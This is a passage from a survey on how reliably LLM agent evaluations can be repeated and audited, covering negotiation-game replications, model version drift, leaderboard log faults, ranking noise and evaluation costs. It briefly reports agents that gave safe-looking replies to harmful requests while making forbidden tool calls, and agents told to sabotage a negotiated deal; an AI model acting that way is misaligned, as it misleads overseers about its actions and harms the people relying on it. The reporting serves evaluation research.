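The second simulation comes from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, a 2024 paper by Abdelnabi and colleagues. Six agents with secret scoring sheets negotiate five issues in a building project, with 720 possible deals. They take turns making proposals for 24 rounds, and then the developer, SportCo, makes a final offer. The offer succeeds if it meets the minimum scores of at least five agents, including SportCo and one other agent with a veto.

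Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the study separately. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) used ten games per model, and *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games* (Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2025) used 20. Both groups had the original code but lacked the prompts for one experiment that removed reasoning steps from the agents' instructions. García and colleagues inferred these prompts from others in the code, and Pollo and colleagues wrote their own. Pollo and colleagues also failed to reconstruct a rule-based baseline, because its code was missing and the original paper didn't define its rule precisely enough. Both groups used the cheaper GPT-4o mini and open-weight models instead of GPT-4, the original study's main model.

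| Original claim | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models are slightly behind the best closed ones | García | Held, by one game in ten |
| Small models can't follow the game's format | García | Held for open-weight models |
| Reasoning steps in the prompt lead to better outcomes | García | Held, but Pollo's figures disagree |
| All parties can gain from a deal | García | Held, but among acceptable deals one party's gain is usually another's loss |
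| The game measures cooperation, communication and negotiation | García | Failed |
| Users can compare models' negotiating skill objectively | Pollo | Failed, because the order of models depends on the game |
| The games are adjustable and diverse | Pollo | Adjustable, but no good evidence of diversity |
| Greedy or hostile agents harm the group | Pollo | Reported as held, but the figures are mixed |

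The most damaging result contradicts the claim that the game measures negotiation. García and colleagues had SportCo's agent propose a deal alone, after reading only the public description of the game. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in nine of ten games, compared with eight of ten after a full negotiation. Anyone can guess a lot from the description, such as that the Environmental League will reject permanent ecological damage. The other parties don't vote, because the software accepts an offer for them if their score is high enough. A change in the model can't easily explain this result, because both success rates come from the same study.

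The two groups' results differ on whether the reasoning steps helped. In García and colleagues' games, GPT-4o mini succeeded 3 times out of 10 without any of the steps and 7 times out of 10 with all of them. In Pollo and colleagues' games, it succeeded 13 times out of 20 without the steps and 12 times out of 20 with them. A change of model is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI's retirement schedule lists only one dated version of GPT-4o mini. The disagreement could come from differences in the groups' prompts or from chance. If the true success rates without reasoning steps were equal, results as far apart as 3 in 10 and 13 in 20 would occur about 12% of the time.

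Pollo and colleagues report that the claim about greedy and hostile agents held. Greedy agents kept more for themselves, but that didn't always harm the group. In the original study, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 63% when one agent tried to sabotage the deal without a specific target. GPT-4o mini's rose from 55% to 90% under the same condition, and it also rose in three of the other five variants. But the harm from a greedy SportCo, which makes the final offer, carried over to every model.

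Two open-weight models appear in both the original study and Pollo and colleagues' replication. Llama-2-13B fell from 57% to 30%, and Mixtral 8x7B from 65% to 30%. If the original study played about 20 games with each, a combined drop this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The published weights hadn't changed, so the difference must come from how the groups ran or scored the models. Pollo and colleagues quantized both models, storing the weights with fewer bits to fit smaller hardware. They also fixed a fault in the original software, which had replaced an unreadable final offer from SportCo with its last readable one, raising the scores of models with formatting problems. Either change could explain the drop. Llama-2-13B did even worse for García and colleagues, failing to complete eight of its ten games.

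The groups also disagree about a figure that doesn't depend on any language model. García and colleagues count 77 acceptable deals in the basic game, after correcting a fault in the analysis code, while Pollo and colleagues count 55. Anyone can calculate this number from the scoring sheets, so two groups using the same rules should get exactly the same answer. It makes sense to check such figures before paying to run any games.

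### How a model changes behind its name

Outside researchers have measured version drift since at least 2023, when Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models and found large changes on some tasks. The causes have since become easier to trace because developers publish more change logs and incident reports.

The simplest reason a later run may test a different model is an alias, a name that the developer can point to a new model. Curvo and colleagues accessed DeepSeek-V3 through the name `deepseek-chat`. By April 2026, according to DeepSeek's Chinese-language change log, that name pointed to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the company planned to switch it off on July 24. A group that reran the GovSim code in May would have tested a different model without getting an error.

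The model behind a name can also change when the name includes a version number. DeepSeek later replaced the model behind its V4-Flash service with one of the same size and structure but with new post-training, the last stage of training, which shapes a model's behaviour. A score for "DeepSeek-V4-Flash" could therefore refer to either model unless the evaluators give a date. OpenAI offers dated versions, called snapshots, and aliases for them. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user lists `gpt-4o` as an alias for the August 2024 snapshot. Curvo and colleagues used the May 2024 snapshot, so a later group would need its full dated name to get the same model.

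Changes in the software around a model can look like changes in the model itself. In early 2026, users complained that Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its agent products, including Claude Code. The API, through which developers call the model directly, was unaffected.

| Change | In effect (2026) |
|---|---|
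| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | April 16 to April 20 |

A group that tested Claude Code on April 12 would have avoided all three changes, but the same test a week earlier or later could have given a different score. Setting the reasoning effort explicitly would have prevented the first problem. The other two were harder to notice. The 25-word limit passed several weeks of Anthropic's own tests before a broader set showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Given the typical variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 3-point drop takes about four runs of all 500 tasks before the change and four after.

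Saved trajectories can reveal changes that don't show up in scores. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing about 235,000 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code right away. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms described in the two match closely.

Retirement is at least visible, since requests to the old model stop working. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and o3 on December 11, 2026. That will remove two of the four models in Chupilkin's war games and the model that led the AI Diplomacy comparison. GPT-4o mini, which both negotiation replications used, will shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but gave only three for GPT-4o mini. *Relational Priors as Convergence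 Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a GovSim study as recent as August, used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which retire on the same January day.

The same snapshot can also have different lifespans on different services. In 2025, Microsoft listed November 11 of that year as the Azure retirement date for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo snapshots that Curvo and colleagues used. OpenAI included `gpt-4-turbo` in its own notice of shutdowns for 2026, and a user in the *Deprecation notice* thread complained that the list named the alias but not the snapshot behind it.

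The host of an open-weight model can affect how long the model stays available, and Epoch AI's tests showed that it can also affect the score. A host can also quantize the weights or change its settings at any time without changing the model's name. Two evaluations that use the same open weights therefore have the same configuration only if the host and numerical precision also match.

### What a failed replication can mean

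When a replication gives a different result, the original claim may have been false, the model may have changed, or the new group's prompts and software may differ from the original ones in a way that affects the result. The result alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested well-known prompting tricks on six models. One was the instruction "Let's think step by step", which an earlier study had found to raise accuracy by an average of 36%. They found no overall improvement from it. They had expected such a failure and said it would show the original claims to be "either wrong or not generalizable".

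Telling a model to reason step by step may have helped in 2022 and since become unnecessary, because newer models often do so without being told. Vaugrante and colleagues object that GPT-3.5 didn't benefit from the instruction either, although it often answers without such reasoning. But they also used different tasks from the original study and told the models how to format their answers. They ran every test within 12 days in June 2024, so their data can't show how the older models would have done on the same tasks.

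### Running the old setup beside the new one

The remedy is a bridging design, in which the new group also runs the old configuration. Suppose the original study reported that 80% of games ended in a deal, and a new group gets 50% with a new model and its own prompt. Let $Y_{mp}$ be the success rate the new group measures with model $m$ and prompt $p$, where 0 means old and 1 means new, and let $Y_{\text{pub}}$ be the published rate. The difference between the two studies then splits into three parts:

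$$Y_{11} - Y_{\text{pub}} = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{00} - Y_{\text{pub}}).$$

The first part is the effect of changing the model, and the second is that of changing the prompt. The third shows whether the original configuration still gives its original result. The table gives three invented outcomes, all ending at 50%.

| Old model, old prompt | Old model, new prompt | New model, new prompt | Likely explanation |
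|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 77% | 50% | The new model behaves differently |
| 81% | 52% | 50% | The result depends on the prompt |
| 51% | 50% | 50% | The original result was wrong or lucky, or something changed behind the old name |

Also running the new model with the old prompt would show whether the two models respond differently to the change of prompt. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 80% from one of 50% takes about 39 games for each combination of model and prompt, more than either negotiation replication included.

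An open-weight control helps with the last row. This is a model whose weights the evaluators can store and test in both the original study and the repetition. If its score stays the same, the software and scoring probably haven't changed, so the remaining explanations are a mistake or luck in the original study, or a change in the hosted model. A large original sample would make luck unlikely. If the control's score changes too, the cause is more likely to be the software, the scoring or the way the group runs the model.

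The replications contain accidental controls of this kind. In GovSim, the open-weight models failed again and the hosted ones succeeded again, so the repaired code seems to have preserved the original test. In the negotiation game, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral both succeeded about half as often as in the original study. This suggests that Pollo and colleagues' setup was harder than the original, and that part of any gap between their GPT-4o mini results and the published GPT-4 results may not be due to the models.

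A bridge, which runs the old and new models on the same tasks, is possible only while both are available. OpenAI advises customers to do this with typical requests before switching models. An evaluator who gets a retirement notice can do it with the whole benchmark. Anyone who wants to use GPT-4o mini to connect new negotiation results to the two replications has until January 14.

The bridge also has to use the actual mix of agents, because models that perform alike in uniform groups can perform differently in mixed ones. In Curvo and colleagues' fishing game, groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo earned 120.0 out of a possible 120, and groups made up only of DeepSeek-V3 earned 119.4. When a single GPT-4o mini joined four copies of DeepSeek-V3, the lake lasted all 12 months in every run, but when it joined four copies of GPT-4-turbo, the lake lasted less than four months on average.

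Errors accumulate when evaluators link generations of models through a series of bridges. If each bridge has a standard error of 5 points, four independent bridges in a row have a combined standard error of 10 points. Including the same control in every study avoids this accumulation because evaluators can use it to compare any two studies directly. They still have to assume that a change in the software affects the control and the other models equally, and the experiments on harnesses give some reason to doubt this.

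### Open weights or the strongest models

Testing only open-weight models would avoid most of these problems. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) does this with nine models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families. Once other groups have saved the weights, nobody can retire those copies, so this kind of study should stay repeatable for years.

GovSim shows what a study can miss by testing only open-weight models. Of the original models that Curvo and colleagues reran, every open-weight one emptied the lake within two months, and only GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived without the special prompt. Results from the open-weight models alone would have suggested that language models can't share a lake, when the best models of the day already could. DeepSeek-V3, also open-weight, later matched GPT-4-turbo, but studying how the strongest current models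 behave in a group usually means testing hosted ones.

Open weights also don't guarantee that a study can be repeated. Curvo and colleagues could run most of their open models on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, but DeepSeek-V3 was too large, so they used the company's service and its moving alias. A new version may also reach the service before anyone can download it. In August, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) described a model that was available only through an API, and Willison couldn't confirm whether DeepSeek would release the weights. Repeating a study with a downloadable model also requires the model's exact name. The list in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* includes "smolLM2.1:7b", apparently a misprint for the SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

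For most community evaluations, the best compromise is to test the strongest hosted models for the main result and include one or two small open-weight models as controls. The controls don't need to be good at the task, but their scores need room to rise or fall. Llama-2-7B would be a poor control for the fishing game, since it empties the lake in the first month with or without the universalization prompt. With that prompt, Mistral-7B lasts 6.7 months on average, so a change in the software could lengthen or shorten its survival time.

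## Audits of published scores and logs

An auditor needs only the files that the evaluators published, while a group that repeats a study needs money and working models. If the files include the verdict on each task, the auditor can recalculate a ranking. If they also record the agents' actions, the auditor can replay those actions in the original environment, which is often ordinary software, and grade the outcome again without calling a model.

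Researchers can also use old files to answer questions that the original evaluators didn't ask. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) reanalysed 4,855 published cases in which an agent's written reply to a harmful request looked safe. In 1,002 of them, the agent had made a forbidden tool call. In another release of multi-agent software projects, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful run. Masters and colleagues consider this consistent with coordination overhead, but hard tasks would also produce this pattern because they take more work and fail more often. Comparing failed and successful runs of the same task would be a better test.

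### Conversations that never reached the grader

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), Liu, who also wrote the harness comparison with Han, audited two public leaderboards without running an agent. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose organisers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2026). The other was the leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test tau-bench.

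HAL tested models on tau-bench's 50 airline tasks in two harnesses, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and Generalist, which could work on many benchmarks. Liu compared them on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. Across the nine models that HAL ran in both harnesses, Generalist scored 13 points lower overall, and it scored lower with eight of the nine. A reader could easily conclude that using a general-purpose harness greatly reduces accuracy.

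The gap came from how conversations ended. The benchmark grades a conversation only after the agent calls a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. Generalist often sent a last message and quit. The customer usually didn't reply with the marker, so the grader never ran and the software recorded a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations and 51% of Generalist's.

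Liu replayed the agents' actions from the ungraded conversations and applied the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, which eliminated the 13-point gap. Generalist still scored lower with seven of the nine models, but the difference was 3 points or less for five of them, and each model's score rests on only 40 to 82 conversations.

The regraded comparison is fairer, but 43% is a poor measure of skill. If a task's reference solution only reads the database, the benchmark passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. ddkang reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. HAL's page about these tasks, *Benchmark*, acknowledges faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50.

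Liu's figures imply that about 77 conversations changed from failure to success, but only 23 of them were on tasks that require a change to the database. The agent had made the required change in all 23, so these were solved tasks recorded as failures. Correcting them raised Generalist's score on such tasks from 28% to 33%. Liu doesn't give Tool-Calling's score on the same tasks, so the tie between the two may not hold for them.

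### Double-counted costs and misattributed actions

HAL's cost column had a different fault. The logging software could record a model call twice, once in a wrapper program and once in the provider's own client, with the same response and token count in both entries. HAL added up every entry. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had a total exactly twice the correct cost, and 46 had the correct total.

Whether HAL doubled a cost depended on the harness and the provider, so an agent could look more expensive than one that cost more to run. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, all ten runs in one harness had correct costs, while most runs in the other two harnesses cost about half what HAL listed. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98, but Liu calculates that it cost $74.99. According to the page, its costs ignore discounts for cached text, so even the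 lower figure may exceed what HAL paid.

Arjmandi caught a similar mistake in his own accounts by checking them against the bill. Outsiders can't see HAL's bill, but it is hard to explain any other way why the ratio is exactly two in 70 runs.

The published trajectories also contained actions that the agents never took. To check whether an agent left the database in the right state, the grader resets the data and carries out the reference solution. The same software records the agent's and the grader's actions in a single list, which HAL published as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the list contained the complete reference solution. Anyone who trained a model on these records or used them to study how agents work would partly be using the reference solutions.

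Replaying the lists as published reproduced the recorded result in 70% of the records whose reference solution had at least two steps. Removing the grader's actions raised this to 92%. These actions are difficult to remove because some are in the middle of a record. The first version of Liu's audit, in September, searched for them only at the end and so misclassified 73 Generalist conversations as ungraded. Liu has since corrected the figures, which was possible because the audit's scripts and data are also public.

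### Old conversations under a newer grader

When the maintainers of τ²-bench change the grading software, users can regrade old files with the new version, which is meant to keep old and new results comparable. Liu tested this in three of the benchmark's domains.

| | Banking | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Grading code | Success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Environment rebuilt without some tools |
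| Notice to users | Warning that scores aren't comparable | Fixes listed, no such warning | Warnings during the regrade, but no error |
| Effect | 4 of 136 pairs of submissions changed order | Scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was a proper correction and turned no success into a failure, but it moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A ranking that mixes scores from before and after such a correction would be wrong, even though each score was correct under the rules at the time.

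The telecom result was clearly a software fault. The software identified files from a solo mode by a single agent name. Four of these files used a closely related agent with a different name, so the software rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools failed, but the software still printed a score. One result fell from 99% to 17%. A file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

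### The response and the proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL faults on September 3, 2026. On October 7 a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three, and the leaderboard had carried notices about them since October 5. According to the notices, Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and users should strip the reference actions from the records. HAL hadn't recalculated the costs by early November, and the archives were unchanged. The maintainers of tau-bench and τ²-bench hadn't replied to Liu's reports by then, and a volunteer's repair for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

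Liu proposes five checks:

- Report the share of runs that reached the grader beside each score.
- Count each model response once, and print the ratio between the raw and corrected totals.
- Label every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.
- Name the grader's version with each score, publish the changes that a regrade makes, and stop the regrade if too many replayed calls give different results.
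- Put a list of known errors inside the archive, so that it travels with later copies.

These take little effort, and the first would have exposed HAL's largest fault immediately. Readers who saw "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would be suspicious. Few projects publish similar figures. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that reported failed or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped such runs without showing a count, and others scored them as ordinary failures.

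The choice of scoring rule can change results even when the software works as intended. Two public sets of GPT-4o results on SWE-bench Verified differ by 15.6 points if missing answers count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are excluded. One agent submitted no answer on 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other on four. On tau-bench, replacing one published grading rule with another reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same recorded tool calls.

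A multi-agent leaderboard would need such counts for every player, because agents in Secret Mafia rose in the rankings through other agents' errors. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategy games, comes close to providing them. It publishes its excluded matches and a log of repairs, and reports that its software had to replace at most 0.33% of any model's moves because they were unreadable. Murphy's Agent Island logs include details of how the software read some of the votes, so outsiders could at least look for misread ones.

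Partial logs limit what an audit can find. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires entrants to supply trajectories for every passing trial and asks the community to help find cheating afterwards. Outsiders can therefore find false successes, but not solved tasks that were recorded as failures, as happened with Generalist at HAL.

### Which ranks support a winner

Even correct verdicts may not show which of two agents is better. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, sets out a way to decide this from public records. An auditor first chooses a mix of tasks and a source of verdicts, and checks that both agents attempted every kind of task in the mix. The score of agent $a$ is then

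$$\hat\psi(a) = \sum_x \pi_x\,\hat p_{a,x},$$

where $\hat p_{a,x}$ is its success rate on tasks of kind $x$ and $\pi_x$ is the weight of that kind. Huang names a winner only if the 95% interval for the difference between two scores excludes zero and the difference is at least 2 points.

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come unevenly from 12 software projects, and Huang recalculated the scores with each project weighted equally. Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 led TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code by 79.2% to 78.8% on the ordinary score, but trailed it by 76.8% to 78.0% with equal weights. Both intervals span about 15 points, which is too wide to support either ranking.

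Of the 45 pairs among the top ten agents, five had a winner by Huang's rule, one had a result that depended on the mix of tasks, and 39 were unresolved. Those five results are doubtful, because 45 separate tests of equally good agents would produce about two false differences on average. When Huang widened the intervals to account for the 45 comparisons, no pair had a winner.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), led by a different Liu, compared each of the top 30 agents with the next, keeping the ordinary mix of tasks. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. The median gap between neighbours was one task, while the median number of tasks that only one of the two solved was 61. An agent would need a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, for a significant result against the assumption that chance decided each of those 61.

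The leading agents also mostly solve the same tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, which leaves 164 that can distinguish them. Agents with neighbouring ranks are easier to separate on SWE-bench's full test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores. On that set, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, also found no significant difference between neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 or OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks. They then examined errors in SWE-bench's verdicts. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted repairs, and this correction reversed the order of eight of 18 neighbouring pairs. Deleting the same share of successes at random reversed about as many, so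 the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The correction did help at the top, where the number of agents indistinguishable from the leader fell from 23 to five.

The problem persists when coding agents compete head to head. *SWE-Duel* (2026) ranked 11 competitors but could not distinguish any two neighbours at the 95% level. It did find larger differences, with Claude Opus 4.8 placing somewhere between first and sixth in mini-SWE-agent and between seventh and ninth in Claude Code.

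Huang's other cases show how much rankings depend on the available records. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts judged the runs, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Llama 3.3 had no runs on one group of tasks, so no ranking of all four agents could include that group. On the Open Agent leaderboard, all 66 pairs among the top 12 had a stable winner. But the leaderboard publishes only totals, so Huang couldn't estimate the uncertainty from individual tasks, and its ranking may look firmer than SWE-bench's simply because it releases less data.

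### What benchmark papers disclose

An auditor also has to know what produced each score. Liu and colleagues found a single usable model name for only 61 of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked the papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four with static questions, to see whether a reader could work out from each paper and its public code what the researchers had run. They scored each field 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

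| Field | What it covers | Agent mean | Static mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Tools, prompt, stopping rule, exact environment | 0.44 | n/a |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling, attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts by type and task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

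None of the eight agent papers gave an inference cost by the audit's standard, although AgentBench gave approximate numbers of model calls. None identified its software environment by a digest, which is a code computed from the software's contents and changes if anyone alters them. Several gave only a name, which someone can later attach to different software.

The harness field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, slightly raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the average. The gap between the static and agent averages comes mainly from the cost and benchmark identity fields, and the cost scores aren't quite consistent. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench reported training time and got zero. Giving MBPP zero as well would lower the static average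 to 0.59.

One auditor scored every paper once, using only the abstracts and code repositories for two of the agent papers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor might change two or three scores by one step. Three such changes among the agent papers would move their average by less than 0.04, so the gap would remain. A stricter or looser rule for partial disclosure could have a larger effect. The sample is also small and consists of papers that introduced benchmarks, so it provides little evidence of how well volunteers document their own runs today.

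Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that a score is correct. HAL published its code, costs and full logs, but it still had errors, including in the costs and logs.

### Faults that leave no trace

Liu could find HAL's faults because the raw logs contradicted the published results. Comparing the two would not reveal a fault that affected both in the same way. For example, in Epoch AI's case of a host that never received the reasoning setting, the evaluator's log would show the setting as requested. The same problem arises if someone deletes crashed runs before publishing the archive, or if a provider changes a model without changing its name. Running the released code again would repeat any fault in that code.

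These audits also can't show how common such faults are. Liu expects many more, because other boards also have to decide when a run has ended, add up layered logs and update their graders. This is plausible, but Liu infers it from how the software works. Liu audited two boards and found faults in both. Even if they were a random sample, this would rule out only rates below about 22%, and they weren't random, because both had published enough to audit.

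Masters and colleagues found that most public agent releases keep only the final outputs. Boards that publish nothing may have more faults because nobody outside has checked them, or fewer if their software is simpler. Only their organisers could find out, by running the same checks on their private logs.

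## What evaluations cost and how cost shapes them

Auditing published files is nearly free, but new runs cost money, so the organisers' budget limits how many runs, models and opponents they can test. Each agent also has an allowance of tokens, attempts or minutes, which is a condition of the test. Increasing this allowance can change the score itself, whereas more money for the organisers makes the score more precise.

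### The organisers' bill

Published costs for agent evaluations range from hundreds of dollars to more than a million. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of multi-agent games for testing social intelligence, lists a cost of about $170 for its leaderboard tournament. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that must cooperate without communicating, cost about $1,000 in model calls.

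Kaggle Game Arena is far larger. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues report that its 147,015 games cost $1.438 million, or about $9.80 each. Poker made up a fifth of the games but 72.5% of the cost, because each poker game lasts 100 hands and costs about $35. The other nine types of game averaged a little over $3 per game. Even with a scheduler that skips settled pairings, adding 16 new models cost about $40,000 per model.

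The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, at a cost of about $40,000. HAL ran most configurations only once because repeats were too expensive, so it couldn't calculate how much their scores vary between runs. On a web-browsing benchmark, it tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4.1, which would have cost an estimated $20,000. HAL spent another $1,000 on a harness that it had to exclude because the harness's worked examples included questions from the test.

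Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running every evaluation eight times would raise HAL's cost to about $320,000. HAL's software-repair benchmark has only 50 tasks, and repeated runs can't make up for that shortage, so some of the extra money would be better spent on new tasks.

The same article lists what one configuration costs on each benchmark. On GAIA the price ranges from $7.80 to $2,829, so the same money could test one expensive configuration or more than 300 cheap ones. (These prices come from HAL's leaderboard before an audit found that it had doubled many costs, so the upper figure may be too high.)

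### The agent's allowance

A cap on each run keeps the bill predictable, but it can also affect which agents look good. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

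Where extra tokens do help, newer models tend to gain the most. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing security tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it had the same chance of completing tasks that take a person about four hours. A low token limit can therefore hide much of the difference between a new model and an old one.

Whether a cap is set in dollars or hours also affects the comparison. Most runs in *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of discovery in games, had a limit of $200 per game, and several models had a limit of 12 hours. A run that reached its limit counted as a loss. An equal dollar limit gives a cheap model far more tokens than an expensive one. At the prices HAL used in September 2025, $200 would buy 2.7 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.1 and 500 million from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A time limit favours models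 that run on fast servers.

Even two token limits may not be comparable. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) allows 5 million tokens per run, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) allows 100 million, but the two papers count tokens differently. The first counts a cached input token as a tenth of a fresh one and an output token as two fresh ones, while the second counts every token equally. A run with 1 million fresh input tokens, 20 million cached ones and 500,000 output tokens would count as 4 million tokens under the first method and 21.5 million under the second.

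Evaluators should also tell agents their budget in advance. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, points out that the best strategy for a day of work may differ from the best strategy for a week. An agent's score partway through a long run therefore may not show how it would have scored with a smaller budget.

### Higher scores from repeated attempts

An agent can also spend its allowance on trying again. If it solves a task 30% of the time and can tell when it has succeeded, its chance of solving the task in five independent attempts is

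$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

Retrying raises the score without improving the model. If the agent stops at its first success, it makes 2.8 attempts on average, so the higher score costs nearly three times as much. In practice, the gain is usually smaller, because agents fail some tasks almost every time.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, which first appeared in 2024, used this problem to argue for cost-controlled comparison, which means judging agents by their scores and their spending together. They tested three elaborate coding agents on 164 short programming problems. These agents debug their code, reflect on their mistakes or search through alternative solutions. Kapoor and Stroebl, who later led HAL, and their colleagues compared them with three simple strategies:

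- Retry: call the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests.
- Warming: do the same, but raise the temperature gradually from 0 to 0.5.
- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after a failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Gains people had credited to planning and reflection could therefore have come from extra attempts.

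Elaborate agents may still be useful, since the problems were short and each came with example tests that the agent could use to decide when to try again. Kapoor and colleagues expect that planning and reflection may help more on harder tasks. But the control is needed for any model or task, because a score is evidence for a clever design only if a plain agent with the same budget does worse.

In a game, an agent can't take back a move after seeing the reply, but before each move its harness can generate ten candidates and choose one, or have several copies of the model vote. A tournament that neither limits nor records spending may therefore reward the entrant with the most money.

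Organisers can also give one model more attempts by accident. In DiG-bench, some models played a game more than once, and parts of the analysis count a game as beaten by Gemini 3.1 Pro if any of its runs won. That is reasonable for checking whether a game can be beaten, but would be unfair in a ranking against models with one run each.

### Plotting score against cost

The Open Agent Leaderboard shows quality and cost side by side. It covers five agent harnesses, five models and six benchmarks, and lists each pair's average success rate and average cost per task. Its announcement gives this top five:

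| Harness | Model | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

A configuration is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other configuration succeeds at least as often for the same cost or less. The first four of these five rows are on the frontier, because success rate and cost both fall from each row to the next. The last row isn't, because Gemini 3 Pro matches its success rate at about a sixth of the cost.

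HAL uses a stricter frontier that allows mixing two agents. Sending a random 47% of tasks to OpenAI Solo and the rest to Gemini 3 Pro would cost $4.39 per task, the same as Smolagent, and succeed about 67% of the time. By this rule, Smolagent and Claude Code drop off the frontier, though Smolagent is only about one percentage point below it, which could easily be noise.

Chance can determine whether a configuration is on the frontier. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 480 three-player matches between 12 configurations across ten board games, so each configuration played each game only 12 times. They then repeatedly resampled the matches. GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness stayed on the frontier in 94% of the resamples for Ark Nova but only 44% for Splendor.

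In HAL, the most expensive model run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, and higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Higher spending clearly didn't guarantee a better score, but the positions of individual models are less certain because most come from single runs and HAL's doubled costs may have moved some of them.

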